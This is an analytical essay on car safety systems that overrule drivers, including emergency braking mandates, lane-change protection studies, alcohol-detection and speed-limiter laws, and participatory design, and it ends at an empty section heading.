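Campaigners and manufacturers both argue that a badly designed safety rule can make roads more dangerous, though they have different rules in mind. While the European Commission was deciding what kinds of speed assistance to accept, the European Transport Safety Council and cycling groups objected to systems that only beep, arguing that annoyed drivers will switch them off. They preferred a system that reduces engine power at the speed limit but lets the driver override it by pressing the accelerator. The Commission allowed both.

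The campaigners were therefore asking for a stronger intervention partly because they expected drivers to tolerate it better. The evidence on lane systems supports their view of the beeps. It is less clear that drivers will accept a car that slows down by itself, especially if it reads the limit as badly as Thatcham's worst performer. Drivers may forgive a mistaken beep more readily than a mistaken loss of power in the overtaking lane. The campaigners' case would be stronger if they also asked for much better accuracy.

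Manufacturers argue that the American braking standard's no-contact requirement will make cars brake so early that they sometimes stop when neither their own drivers nor the drivers behind expect it. On 17 January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked a federal court to review the standard, though its *Petition for Review* (2025) gives no reasons. Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (April 2026) that the lawsuit, further regulatory action and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers uncertain.

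The manufacturers' point follows from how detection works. Braking earlier means acting on a less certain prediction, so p falls unless the sensors improve. But NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. Most new American cars already had some form of emergency braking, under a voluntary commitment that twenty manufacturers made in 2016, so a weaker rule would mostly require what manufacturers already do. That commitment covers only low speeds, while NHTSA noted that the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen above 40 km/h and that 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

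### The American proposal to wait until 2031

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving large carmakers until September 2031, instead of September 2029, to comply with its automatic emergency braking mandate. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. The agency still has to consider public comments before it can change the dates, although its headline, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, presents the extension as settled.

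NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the reason was that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. In 2024 the agency had called the technology significantly more mature and reported that many cars from model years 2019 and 2020 could repeatedly avoid a collision, even at speeds above those in its existing tests. The two statements can both be true, since a car can pass some tests without passing all of them every time, but they show how much the agency's expectations have changed.

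Cathy Chase, the president of a coalition of safety groups and insurers, called the delay in requiring automatic emergency braking unnecessary in Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). She pointed out that about 90% of new cars already have some form of emergency braking and that the industry had been given more than five years. She also found it odd that the government was speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking, while slowing its use in ordinary ones. Carrier Management (2024) reported that David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, considered even the original deadline needlessly late.

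Chase's 90% figure is weaker support than it sounds, because a car can have emergency braking without meeting the standard, and the tests on 2025 models suggest that many cars don't meet it. Her comparison with driverless cars is better, although those cars usually have more sensors than an ordinary buyer would pay for.

NHTSA's reason for the delay is that cars don't brake well enough for real dangers. Manufacturers complain that cars brake too often when there is no danger, but NHTSA has offered no new evidence of this. Its proposal gives the public and the industry 60 days from publication in the Federal Register to submit data on mistaken braking and the safety risks of unexpected stops.

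To settle the argument, carmakers would have to submit the number of times their cars braked automatically, the share of those interventions that were mistaken, and how the mistaken ones ended, because a count of complaints would not be enough. If they also reported how often drivers pressed the accelerator or steered during the braking, and what happened next, NHTSA could estimate a and b from real journeys. Manufacturers that collect fleet-wide data may already hold much of this. They have a reason to publish it if it supports their case against the standard, but regulators should ask for it either way.

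## How do drivers react to being overruled?

Records from cars could show how often drivers press the accelerator during automatic braking, but not what they think of being overruled. Researchers study this by putting people in driving simulators, having the simulated car take over, and questioning them afterwards. Simulators allow researchers to stage near-collisions safely, though participants don't expect to get hurt.

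### A rescue at a junction

In *Designing a Guardian Angel*, Maurer, Erbach and colleagues tested a simulated car that takes control from someone driving manually. The 24 participants came from the car-parts maker Bosch and a university in Pforzheim, and each drove two routes. On one, a police car sped across the junction just as the driver pulled away from the stop line, and the driver's car braked and steered slightly left to avoid it. On the other, which involved no danger, the researchers asked drivers to take a photo and write a message on their phones so that they would miss a road sign. The car then braked hard and made the turn for them at the last moment. When the car took over, half the participants heard only a beep, and the other half heard a voice explain why.

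Afterwards, 23 of the 24 drivers wanted the safety function in their own car. The one who refused had heard the beep, believed the situation was under control and felt accused of a mistake. Opinions of the automatic turn were more mixed. One driver liked it because they often got lost, while another said it felt like an emergency. Of the twelve who heard only a beep on that route, eight disliked the signal because they couldn't tell from it what the car was doing. Only two of the twelve who heard the voice were unhappy with it. Almost everyone also wanted a warning before the car took over, though giving one is often impossible in an emergency.

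The researchers also filmed the drivers' feet and found that most drivers kept pressing the accelerator while the car was avoiding the police car, presumably because they had just been pulling away. They may not have pressed hard enough to cancel emergency braking in a real car, but this is another reason to doubt that a driver who presses the accelerator has decided to overrule the car. On the route without danger, however, drivers did resist by steering against the turn, braking or accelerating.

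Participants were less enthusiastic in a questionnaire about trust and responsibility. Only eight were willing to hand over control in critical situations, ten said it depended, and six wanted to drive without automation. Maurer and colleagues contrast the eight with the 23 who had wanted the function. The difference is partly due to the questions, since people can welcome one particular rescue without trusting cars in general. But some individual answers were hard to reconcile. One driver trusted nobody else at the wheel, yet would trust the automation on narrow mountain roads. Another wanted the car's decisions to override the driver's orders, "provided that these decisions are correct", a condition that leaves open what should happen when they are wrong.

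Twenty of the participants were under 40, and all but one described themselves as keen on technology. They had also seen the safety function work only once, in a situation where it was obviously needed. The study therefore shows that such people like a successful rescue, but it is much weaker evidence of how the wider public would respond to the system.

### Nine takeovers in twelve minutes

Drivers in Cork had a rougher experience. In *Handing Over the Keys*, Linehan, Murphy and colleagues (2019) put 12 people, who had been driving for almost 20 years on average, in a full-size Volkswagen Polo surrounded by screens. Each made one ordinary drive and one in which the car took over at hazards, such as a pedestrian crossing the road or a vehicle reversing out of a driveway. When the car took over, a tone sounded and the pedals and steering wheel had no effect for 5 to 30 seconds.

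In interviews afterwards, most participants described the loss of control as unpleasant. Some said they would "hate" it or called it "scary". They minded less when they knew that they had reacted too late, and one was relieved that the car had saved a pedestrian. Not knowing why the car had acted bothered them most. One driver wondered what danger they had missed, and others insisted that the takeover had been unnecessary. Getting control back could also be unsettling, because drivers who had just been overruled might wonder whether they were fit to continue.

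Several participants felt that the car was judging them, and the experiment's instructions may have encouraged this. The researchers had told them that the car might not take over at all, "depending on the quality of your driving", but it took over nine times however they drove. Someone who believed the instructions had good reason to take each intervention as criticism. One participant reported concentrating harder to keep the car from taking over, but this effect might wear off with longer use.

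The same people were surprisingly open to being monitored, and suggested sensors for tiredness, alcohol and attention. They worried more about insurers getting the data than about the monitoring itself. Many thought the system would be good for other drivers. One saw the safety benefits and thought everyone should have it, "just not me".

Linehan and colleagues included so many takeovers to prompt discussion, and they do not claim that their twelve interviews represent drivers in general. Their recommendations are still sensible. They suggest that a car could add force to the driver's own braking instead of shutting the driver out, and could explain afterwards why it acted. Participants in the guardian angel study reacted more favourably to the spoken explanation, which supports the second suggestion.

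### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

Hard protection stops the driver's steering from taking effect, while soft protection only makes the wheel heavier. Aircraft designers faced this choice before carmakers did. Flight-control software can keep a pilot inside the flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. Airbus uses hard limits, which pilots cannot exceed while the protection is working. Boeing uses soft limits. Warnings sound and the controls get heavier near a limit, but the pilot can still exceed it (Aviation Today, 1999).

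Some pilots object to hard limits because they may need to exceed them in rare emergencies. Ron Rogers, an Airbus A320 pilot who worked on aircraft evaluation for the Air Line Pilots Association, wanted pilots to be able to exceed the load limit of 2.5 g (two and a half times the force of gravity) to avoid hitting the ground. He pointed out that too much load may damage an aircraft, but a crash would damage it more.

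Airbus (2023) states that accidents involving loss of control in flight have fallen by 89% for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. This figure is not evidence that hard limits are better than soft ones, because Airbus includes Boeing's 777 and 787 among the aircraft with such protection. Newer aircraft also have other improvements, which may explain part of the fall.

The case for letting the human decide may also be weaker in cars than in aircraft. Inagaki (2008), in *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding*, points out that airline pilots are highly proficient, whereas most drivers get no further training once they have a licence.

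### Blocking a lane change

Suppose a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, use probabilities to compare what hard and soft protection would do. Let d be the probability that the computer detects the lane change, u the probability that it recognises a real danger, and s the probability that the driver gives up on feeling the stiffer wheel. Then

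- hard protection prevents the collision with probability du;
- soft protection prevents it with probability dus.

If d and u are both 0.9 and s is 0.6, hard protection prevents 81% of these collisions and soft protection 49%. Both systems are equally likely to oppose a safe lane change, but the driver can override soft protection.

Inagaki's (2018) essay on whether machines can prevent accidents caused by human error, *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？*, describes a hypothetical case in which a petrol tanker brakes suddenly in front of a car. The driver may have to swerve, but hard protection could keep the car in its lane because another vehicle is approaching from behind.

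Drivers' reactions to hard protection have varied between experiments. *Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) compared a warning, automatic action and no support in a simulator. Both kinds of support helped prevent accidents, and drivers accepted automatic action as long as it could not surprise them. According to Inagaki and Sheridan, drivers in this experiment and a related one accepted automatic braking well, but did not fully accept hard protection against a lane change. Their explanation is that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want. Drivers had these reservations even though the computer in these experiments never made a mistake.

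Itoh and Inagaki (2012), in *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change*, found less reluctance. They tested a warning, a heavier steering wheel and hard protection as ways to keep drivers from steering into a vehicle in their blind spot. Hard protection prevented more collisions than the heavier wheel did, and drivers found it as acceptable as the other two systems. Drivers may have been less reluctant because they could not see the vehicle, and so had less reason to object to being stopped than someone who had seen a car in the mirror and judged that there was room.

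Muslim and Itoh's *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems* reports three simulator experiments with a total of 130 drivers. In the first, both systems could detect only vehicles in the blind spot, but drivers also met other hazards. One was a combination much like Inagaki's tanker, in which the car ahead stopped suddenly after the lane change had been abandoned. In the second experiment, the systems could detect vehicles throughout the critical part of the next lane. The researchers also added an adaptive system, which steered automatically only when the other vehicle was in the blind spot and otherwise stiffened the steering wheel.

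| System | Collisions when it missed some hazards | Collisions with better detection |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | Not tested | 27 of 40 |
| Stiffer wheel, which the driver could override | 39 of 96 | 10 of 40 |
| Automatic steering, which the driver could not override | 43 of 96 | 0 of 40 |
| Adaptive system | Not tested | 5 of 40 |

Removing the driver's override did not help when the system missed some hazards. When detection was better, automatic steering prevented every collision, but drivers trusted it significantly less than the adaptive system, with which five collisions occurred. A manufacturer that chose the system drivers trusted more would therefore have chosen the less safe one.

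The third experiment followed 42 drivers through four weekly sessions. In the first, without assistance, they had 77 collisions in 168 hazardous situations. In the next three, with the adaptive system, they had 26, 8 and none. Their trust fell after they first used the system and recovered as they practised. Muslim and Itoh credit the training, but the experiment had no untrained group for comparison, and repeating similar hazards would probably have helped anyway. The simulator also probably exaggerates how much the systems would help in real traffic, because it made the blind spot impossible to see, whereas a driver on the road can look over a shoulder.

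### Feeling in control

Drivers' answers may also be a poor guide to how much control they have. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared what drivers did with what they reported. A system is under meaningful human control if it responds to the reasons of the relevant people and at least one person can be held responsible for what it does. The researchers examined these conditions only as they apply to the driver.

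At Delft University of Technology, 24 people aged 23 to 36 wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road. The car kept to 50 km/h and they controlled only the steering, which they shared with the automation in two ways:

- In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both turn the wheel at the same time, and each force adds to the other.
- In traded control, the automation steers until the driver applies more than a slight force. It then gives way, and gradually takes over again once the driver has eased off for more than a second.

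On every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, so the driver had to overrule it to prevent a crash. In the other experiments, the car corrected the driver instead.

The researchers measured several aspects of driving, including reaction time, steering force and how close the car came to a collision. After each drive, participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they felt in control, how responsible they felt, how well they and the car understood each other, and whether they were working together. With haptic shared control, participants reacted sooner, applied less peak steering force and stayed further from a collision. They also seemed to feel more in control, although the researchers treat that comparison as exploratory.

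The data confirmed only one of fifteen predicted links between drivers' behaviour and their ratings. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood him or her. One other link was significant but opposite to the prediction: drivers who reacted later felt more in control. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction calls for a bigger correction, which may give a stronger feeling of having done something. With only 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed weaker links.

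The one confirmed link is a little worrying, because the automation followed a path recorded in advance and did not adapt to any driver. Drivers who felt understood were responding to how little the wheel resisted them. A manufacturer could presumably produce the same feeling by adjusting the steering force, without giving drivers any more influence over where the car goes.

Participants also felt highly responsible under both systems, after the researchers told them they must intervene if the car behaved unsafely. This sense of responsibility is useful if it keeps drivers alert, but it may also lead them to accept blame for a crash that the design gave them little chance of preventing.

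### Does paternalism put buyers off?

Carmakers have a commercial reason to care about these reactions, because a product that overrules its owner may seem paternalistic and become harder to sell. Reactance could make people think less of the product or refuse to use it. But research on technology adoption has largely ignored perceived paternalism, and there is little evidence of how much it affects people's opinions of a product.

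Participants in the guardian angel study also rated the system as a product. They found it more attractive when it prevented a crash than when it made a turn for them, and when it used a voice rather than a beep. The car took control in all these cases, so the system's purpose and explanations seem to matter as well as the loss of control. However, the drivers had been using their phones just before the automatic turn, which may have made that route more stressful and lowered its ratings.

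Drivers may also rate a system well because they do not notice it overruling them. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that if a car blocks the wheel without an alert, a driver who is not trying to steer may never feel it. They count this as an advantage over an unnecessary warning, which would annoy the driver. However, as with the hidden limits in the T-shirt experiment, a favourable rating from such a driver does not show agreement with being overruled.

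### Acceptance after an hour or a month

The participants in these studies agreed only to take part in an experiment. Drivers who want a system after a successful demonstration accept it, but their acceptance does not give a manufacturer the right to impose it. Some participants were also poorly informed. Muslim and Itoh's drivers assumed that their system was completely reliable, and the Cork participants had a false account of when their car would take over.

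Only Muslim and Itoh's training experiment lasted as long as a month, but its drivers spent just a few hours in the simulator, and the hazards they met were planned. An owner may drive for years before the car prevents a crash, and may experience several false activations first. In the Delft experiment and Muslim and Itoh's first experiment, the system erred by missing dangers, so we can learn little from them about how people react when a car brakes unnecessarily.

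Maurer and colleagues asked what participants would do if such a system behaved erratically and they lost trust in it. Fourteen of the 24 said they would stop using it, and two said they would use it again. People do not always do what they predict, and most owners in the American dealership survey had left their emergency braking on. But if the fourteen meant what they said, they would want an off switch, which the American braking standard prohibits manufacturers from providing.

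## Should a car be able to refuse an unfit driver or a speeding one?

A speed limiter that a court imposes on a repeat speeder, like a breath-test device, would be pointless if the driver could switch it off. Both devices take away a choice that most driver-assistance systems leave to the driver.

Emergency braking leaves no time to consult the driver, but a parked car can explain its refusal to start, repeat the test or wait while the driver rings a friend, so there is less excuse for leaving the driver out. A refusal to start is also a judgment on the driver, so a wrong one amounts to a false accusation, whereas a mistake in emergency braking implies nothing about the driver because the system responds to what is in front of the car.

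### Breath tests for convicted drivers

An alcohol interlock is a breath tester wired to the ignition. The driver blows into a tube, and the engine will not start if their breath alcohol is above a set level. Courts in many countries order the devices for people convicted of drink-driving. Most interlocks also require further tests during the journey, to catch drunk drivers who had a sober friend start the car. If the driver fails one of these, the device sounds an alarm and records the failure, but it does not stop the engine, because stalling in traffic would be dangerous.

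NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, calls alcohol interlocks proven for drivers with a previous conviction. Randy Elder and colleagues reviewed 15 studies in 2011 and found that offenders with an interlock in their car were typically about two-thirds less likely to be re-arrested for drink-driving than offenders without one. The difference disappeared after the device was removed.

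Some of these offenders had chosen the interlock over a longer suspension, so they may already have been more careful than the others. But that would not explain why they went back to the usual rate afterwards. The interlock seems to prevent drunk driving without changing the habits behind it, which is a reason to combine it with treatment or leave it in for longer.

Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), an American campaign group, also publishes counts of blocked starts, which run into the millions. These counts are weaker evidence than re-arrests because one person may try three times in an evening, and nobody knows how many blocked drivers then took another car. MADD also campaigns for the devices, so it has an interest in reporting a large number.

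### Section 24220

Ordering interlocks for offenders cannot prevent a first offence. In 2021 the US Congress went further, in section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act. The section tells NHTSA to require "advanced drunk and impaired driving prevention technology" in new passenger vehicles, and it accepts any of the following:

- a system that monitors a driver's performance, identifies whether the driver may be impaired, and then prevents or limits driving;
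- a system that detects a blood alcohol level at or above the legal limit, and then prevents or limits driving;
- a combination of the two.

The system must be accurate and work passively, which NHTSA takes to mean without any direct action by the people in the car. That rules out the ordinary interlock, which requires the driver to blow into a tube. The wording on driver performance is not limited to alcohol, so it could also cover a driver who is exhausted or ill.

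Congress did not specify what the car should do. Kelley Blue Book's *NHTSA’s New ‘Kill Switch’ Law Approaches Key Deadline* mentions a car that does not start or that enters a "limp mode" with limited speed. NHTSA thinks that preventing or limiting movement probably works well before the car sets off. It is harder to intervene once the car is moving, because stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash. This is a problem for systems that assess drivers by how they drive, such as how far they wander in the lane, because these systems can't detect anything until the car is moving.

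The technology isn't ready either. No car in production can passively measure whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. Since 2008 NHTSA has worked with an industry group on sensors that measure alcohol in a driver's breath or through the skin of a finger. Several states have tried breath sensors in their own vehicles, but the driver still has to breathe toward them. Cameras that watch the driver's eyes and face are more common, but most are designed to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness.

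NHTSA's deadline for a final rule was 15 November 2024. Dingell and Lujan (2025), in *Letter to NHTSA on HALT Act*, complained on behalf of the law's supporters in Congress that the deadline had passed without action. The agency's main formal step so far is *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (NHTSA, 2024), an advance notice that asked the public for information and drew more than 3,000 comments. It had still not formally proposed a rule by October 2026, according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a critical column. The law allows an extension to 15 November 2027 and then gives manufacturers two to three years to comply, so compulsory detectors are unlikely before the end of 2029.

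### Is it a "kill switch"?

Opponents of section 24220 call the technology a kill switch, and some mean that officials could turn off a car from a distance. The Ron Paul Institute's *US House of Representatives Refuses to Kill the Automobile ‘Kill Switch’ Mandate* (2026) describes the law as letting the government disable vehicles remotely. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against an amendment that would have blocked funding for the section. IBTimes UK reports that Keith Self, a Texas Republican, wrote afterwards that the government could now "shut off your car whenever it wants".

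The law requires equipment in the car that detects impairment and responds to it. It does not mention a remote command or give the government power to send one. *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* (Consumer Reports) and *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (Hughes, 2026) reject the kill-switch claim, and Consumer Reports adds that 2027 models will not have to detect drunkenness.

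Still, the name "kill switch" has some basis, because a car that meets the standard could refuse to move against its driver's will, and many people would understand the term that way. The statute also leaves many practical questions open. In *Driver Impairment and Privacy*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects NHTSA's rule to settle them. They presumably include whether a car may send its findings to anyone. NHTSA lists cybersecurity among its unsolved problems, and a hacker who could reach the detector might be able to do what critics fear the government will do.

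The dispute continues in Congress. Burlison (2026), in *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri*, proposed in May to repeal the section outright.

### How many refusals would be mistaken?

Suppose one trip in 100 has an impaired driver, and a detector correctly identifies 99% of impaired drivers and 99% of sober ones. In 10,000 trips there are 100 impaired drivers, and the detector stops 99 of them. It also stops 1% of the 9,900 sober drivers, which is another 99, so half the drivers it stops are sober.

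More generally, let q be the share of trips with an impaired driver and e the detector's error rate for both groups. The share of refusals that are mistaken is

e(1−q) / [e(1−q) + (1−e)q].

When impaired drivers are rare, q is small, and most of the drivers refused are sober unless e is even smaller. NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving, or about one in 1,800 trips. The true share may be higher, since people tend to under-report drunk driving, but it would have to be about 18 times as high to reach one in 100.

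| Impaired trips | Accuracy | Impaired drivers refused, per million trips | Sober drivers refused, per million trips | Refusals that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (invented) | 99% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,800 (from NHTSA's figures) | 99% | 550 | 10,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,800 (from NHTSA's figures) | 99.9% | 560 | 1,000 | 64% |
| 1 in 20, for a group of convicted drivers (invented) | 99% | 49,500 | 9,500 | 16% |

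NHTSA warned Congress that even 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year. The agency's own trip figures would put the number at about 227 million, nearly all of them cases in which the car wrongly stopped or limited a sober driver. Someone who makes 1,000 trips a year would be wrongly refused about once. The agency knows of no technology that is claimed to come close to 99.9%.

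A second test would help a great deal. Suppose the drivers stopped in the first example then blew into a tube that is also right 99% of the time. About one of the 99 sober drivers would still be unable to start the car, while 98 of the 99 impaired drivers would fail again. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. A camera that misreads someone's drooping eyelid will misread it again a minute later. But the driver has to blow into the tube, so it is unclear whether the law would count the test as passive, even if only drivers the car suspected had to take it.

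Another remedy is to refuse only people who are very drunk. NHTSA reports that detectors make too many errors around the legal limit of 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood. According to Distillery Trail's *Infrastructure Bill Requires Technology to End Drunk Driving by 2026*, which reprints section 24220, 68% of the fatal alcohol-related crashes in 2019 involved a driver at 0.15 or more. A detector set at that level could address most such crashes and would probably flag far fewer sober people as drunk. But section 24220 ties blood alcohol detection to the legal limit, so Congress might have to amend the section.

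### Speed limiters by court order

Virginia began applying the interlock approach to speeding on 1 July 2026. WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders* describes a demonstration in which the driver pressed the accelerator to the floor. An alarm sounded, but the car stayed at 25 mph on one street and 45 mph on another. The device is about the size of a deck of cards and uses GPS to find each road's speed limit. The District of Columbia and Maryland have passed similar laws, but Virginia is the first state to put one fully into effect.

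Reports disagree about how much choice Virginia judges have in ordering speed limiters. Insurance Journal's *Virginia Bill Requires Speed Limiting Devices on Reckless Drivers’ Cars* (2025) states that courts must order the device for anyone convicted of reckless driving at more than 100 mph. Boleman (2026), in *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers*, writes that judges "may" order it for reckless driving or excessive speeding. Insurance Journal adds that the state must offer the programme to repeat offenders with enough points on their record, as an alternative to losing their licence or going to jail.

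A speed limiter can give these drivers more freedom. Royal Examiner's *Virginia Launches Nation’s First Court-Ordered Speed Limiter Program for Reckless Drivers* reports that supporters want offenders to be able to keep driving to work, to school and for family responsibilities. The limiter's task is also simpler than a drunkenness detector's in one respect, because it involves comparing the car's speed with a set number rather than estimating the driver's condition.

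A speed limiter, however, has to know the correct limit throughout the journey, whereas an interlock mostly acts before the car moves. Thatcham's tests of ordinary speed assistance found one car that was wrong at a quarter of limit changes. A court-ordered device may use better maps, but if it applies a side road's limit on a motorway, the driver cannot override it by pressing the accelerator harder. WTVR's *New Virginia law allows judges to require speed-limiting tech for some drivers* (2026) reports that drivers may exceed the limit for a few seconds to overtake. That is a sensible compromise, but a few seconds would not be enough to correct an error that lasts for a mile.

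The programme is too new for anyone to know whether it reduces crashes. In the British trials of overridable limiters, drivers tended to override the system where they needed it most, which suggests that a firm limit is worth trying with this group.

### A European limiter without an off switch?

The Drive's *The EU still wants to control your speed via satellite* claims that European Commission officials want to move from today's speed assistance, which drivers can override and switch off, to full control of a car's speed. The claim comes from a newspaper's unnamed source, who called the present rules "just an interim stage". The Commission does not appear to have formally proposed this.

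The Commission's known plans are much milder than requiring a device in every car, and some could weaken speed control. In its February 2026 road safety review, the Commission promised member states guidance on managing speed, according to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026). EESC's *Exemption for N2 electric vehicles from speed-limiter requirements* describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 to free some electric vans from the 90 km/h limiters they must now carry. The Commission also wants to freeze safety requirements for small electric cars for ten years, and ETSC objects that this could block stronger speed assistance.

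European law requires new cars to be easy to fit with an alcohol interlock, but it doesn't require them to have one. A court or an employer can then decide which drivers need one.

### Proven offenders and everyone else

The case for fitting detectors in every car rests mainly on harm to others. According to NHTSA, 12,429 people died in 2023 in crashes that involved a driver over the legal limit, about 30% of all American road deaths. Many of the dead were the drunk drivers themselves, but others were passengers, pedestrians and people in other cars who had not agreed to the risk. The soft paternalist's argument for breath-test devices also applies here.

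MADD's *10 Things to Know About the Impaired Driving Prevention Technology Provision* estimates that delay leads to more than 1,000 preventable deaths a month. That is about 12,000 a year, or almost every death in drunk-driving crashes, so the estimate holds only if nearly every car already has a detector that hardly ever fails. The law covers only new vehicles, and cars often last well over a decade, so the first years would bring a small part of that benefit. The technology could still save thousands of lives in the long run, which is a strong reason to keep developing it.

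A convicted driver has much less reason to object to a car's refusal than a driver with no convictions. The offence has been proved at a hearing, and the alternative may be having no licence. A refusal is also less likely to be a mistake when the detector tests people who often drive drunk, as the last row of the table shows. A sober driver with a clean record gets only safer roads in exchange for the refusals.

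Section 24220 has the authority of an elected legislature behind it, and the House has since refused to defund it. This establishes who may impose the detectors, but it does not oblige anyone to accept a bad one. American drivers got rid of the seat-belt interlock within a few years, and they could resist again. A reader's comment at The Autopian quotes what appears to be NHTSA's 2024 notice, in which the agency acknowledges that federal law does not prohibit owners from removing or disabling safety systems. If many sober owners disabled their detectors out of frustration, drunk drivers could use the same methods.

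### Emergencies, records and appeals

A lock-out can also be the wrong response when the detector correctly identifies a drunk driver. Someone who has drunk three glasses of wine may need to escape a wildfire or a violent partner, and driving may then be the lesser danger. The statute lets a car limit driving instead of preventing it. A low top speed might be enough to get away from a violent partner at home, though perhaps not from a wildfire. A designer could also allow one emergency start that the car records. Some drunk drivers would abuse it, but they would know that they had left evidence.

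Those records also create a privacy problem. To find one impaired driver, the system would have to check about 1,800 trips, nearly all by people who have done nothing wrong. Streetsblog USA's *Experts urge feds to get impaired driving tech right* (2024) says in response that the cameras generally work more like sensors and do not store the images. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports wants systems to collect only the data they need and keep it in the car. These limits would meet most of the objection, but drivers have reason to want them written into the rule, not just promised by carmakers. Carmakers have sold customers' driving data without their knowledge, and some drivers' insurance premiums rose as a result.

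Opponents of the mandate also object that it denies people due process. A critic quoted in Blaze Media's *Republicans speak out against 'kill switch' mandate for all new cars* (2026) complains that the dashboard becomes "your judge, your jury, and your executioner". This exaggerates the harm when a wrongful refusal makes a sober person miss a dinner, and a police officer can also keep someone from driving before any trial. But the officer can listen, and the driver can ask for another test and later challenge the result in court. A nurse whose car wrongly refuses to take her to a night shift needs an answer within minutes, so a hearing the following month would be too late. If her insurer or employer learned of the refusal, she would also need a way to correct the record.

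## What would give users a real say?

When a detector wrongly keeps a nurse's car from starting, her first chance to object may come when she is already late for work. She could have been given a say earlier, while engineers were designing the detector or when she set up the car. A say at those stages is usually worth more because it can change the rule as well as a single result. But a company can offer any of these chances while telling people little and letting them change nothing.

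### Before anyone builds the system

In participatory design, the people who will live with a technology help to design it. Users could have the most influence at this stage, because changing a plan is far cheaper than changing a million cars. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the American planner Sherry Arnstein classed informing and consulting people as "tokenism" when officials remain free to ignore what they hear, and reserved the higher rungs for citizens who share in the decision. A project's place on the ladder depends on who took part and what they could change.

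A project at Trinity College Dublin on assistance for older drivers produced a detailed design before any older driver took part. In *Advancing a 'Human Factors & Ethics Canvas' for New Driver Assistance Technologies*, Cahill, Crowley and colleagues describe a "co-pilot" that would use sensors to look for tiredness, stress, illness and alcohol. It would do nothing while the driver was coping, offer help when she was struggling, and step in if she was in danger. The researchers wanted to let people drive safely for longer and to treat ageing as a normal part of life, not a disease.

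The researchers divided older drivers into nine profiles, using published research and data from Ireland's long-running survey of ageing. They then invented characters such as Mary, who needs help with parking, and worked through scenarios in workshops among themselves. Seven of the project's nine stages were complete, but the eighth, co-design with older people, was marked "To do". *Ethical Issues in the New Digital Era*, a book chapter by the same team, lists participatory co-design among its methods but describes the research so far as mostly theoretical.

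By then the team had answered the questions that older drivers might most want to discuss. The team's list of ethical issues includes whether the system or the older adult should determine the level of assistance, and whether the driver should be able to take control at any point. The researchers decided that the driver normally chooses, but that authority passes to the co-pilot if the driver is seriously impaired or incapacitated, or if a dangerous event may be about to happen. This rule is defensible, but a driver with a heart condition might want to argue about how certain the car must be before it takes over, and that would be harder once the specification was finished.

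Starting from survey data was reasonable, since a national survey reaches far more people than a workshop can, including many who would never volunteer for one. But a survey covers only the questions researchers thought to ask, and the team's method allows a project to stop at the survey data. The Centre for Innovative Human Systems' *Human Factors & Ethics Canvas*, a guide to the questions a design team should answer, recommends involving outsiders in the parts on impacts and scenarios but requires only the core team to fill it in.

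Knowledge Transfer Ireland's undated notice, *Driver Sensing and Co Pilot*, offers the technology for licensing and lists insurance and car hire among its applications. The researchers' principles would give drivers control over their own data. An insurer's product could follow those principles, but older people would surely have had views on insurers using the technology. d-real's *Driver Sensing & Inclusive Adaptive Automation for Older Drivers* outlines a later doctoral project at Trinity, which was to include a user-centred study of what older drivers need.

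Other designers also tend to value participation more than they practise it. For *Ageism, Power, and Gaps* (2025), researchers interviewed 18 people who had worked on social robots for older adults. Most stressed that involving older people was important, but some had involved them much more than others.

An American project gave its participants more influence. In *Participatory Design of Emergency Response Systems for Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eskandar, Giang and colleagues (2025) held four online sessions with four outsiders: an older adult, another older adult with mild cognitive impairment, a care partner and a specialist in driver rehabilitation. Together they designed how a self-driving car should respond if, for example, its passenger fell ill or became anxious. The participants cut the list of emergencies to five so that users would not feel overwhelmed. They also reordered the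 car's actions so that it would suggest calling a trusted person before changing the destination. The researchers simplified the text so that an eight-year-old could read it.

Even here, the researchers had drawn up the first list of emergencies and responses, and four people cannot represent older passengers in general. Road Safety Knowledge Centre's *Designing user interfaces for older users of future autonomous vehicles* reports that 145 older people took part in British research for an interface to automated cars. The much smaller American group, however, changed what the car would do in an emergency as well as how the screens looked.

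A project team could avoid tokenism by inviting users before deciding whether the car should take over at all, and by publishing which of their requests it refused and why. It should also recruit people who dislike the idea, since workshop volunteers are probably keener on the technology than most. Even a good workshop gives a say only to those who attend, and only over the software as it stands until the next update.

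### Choosing settings in advance

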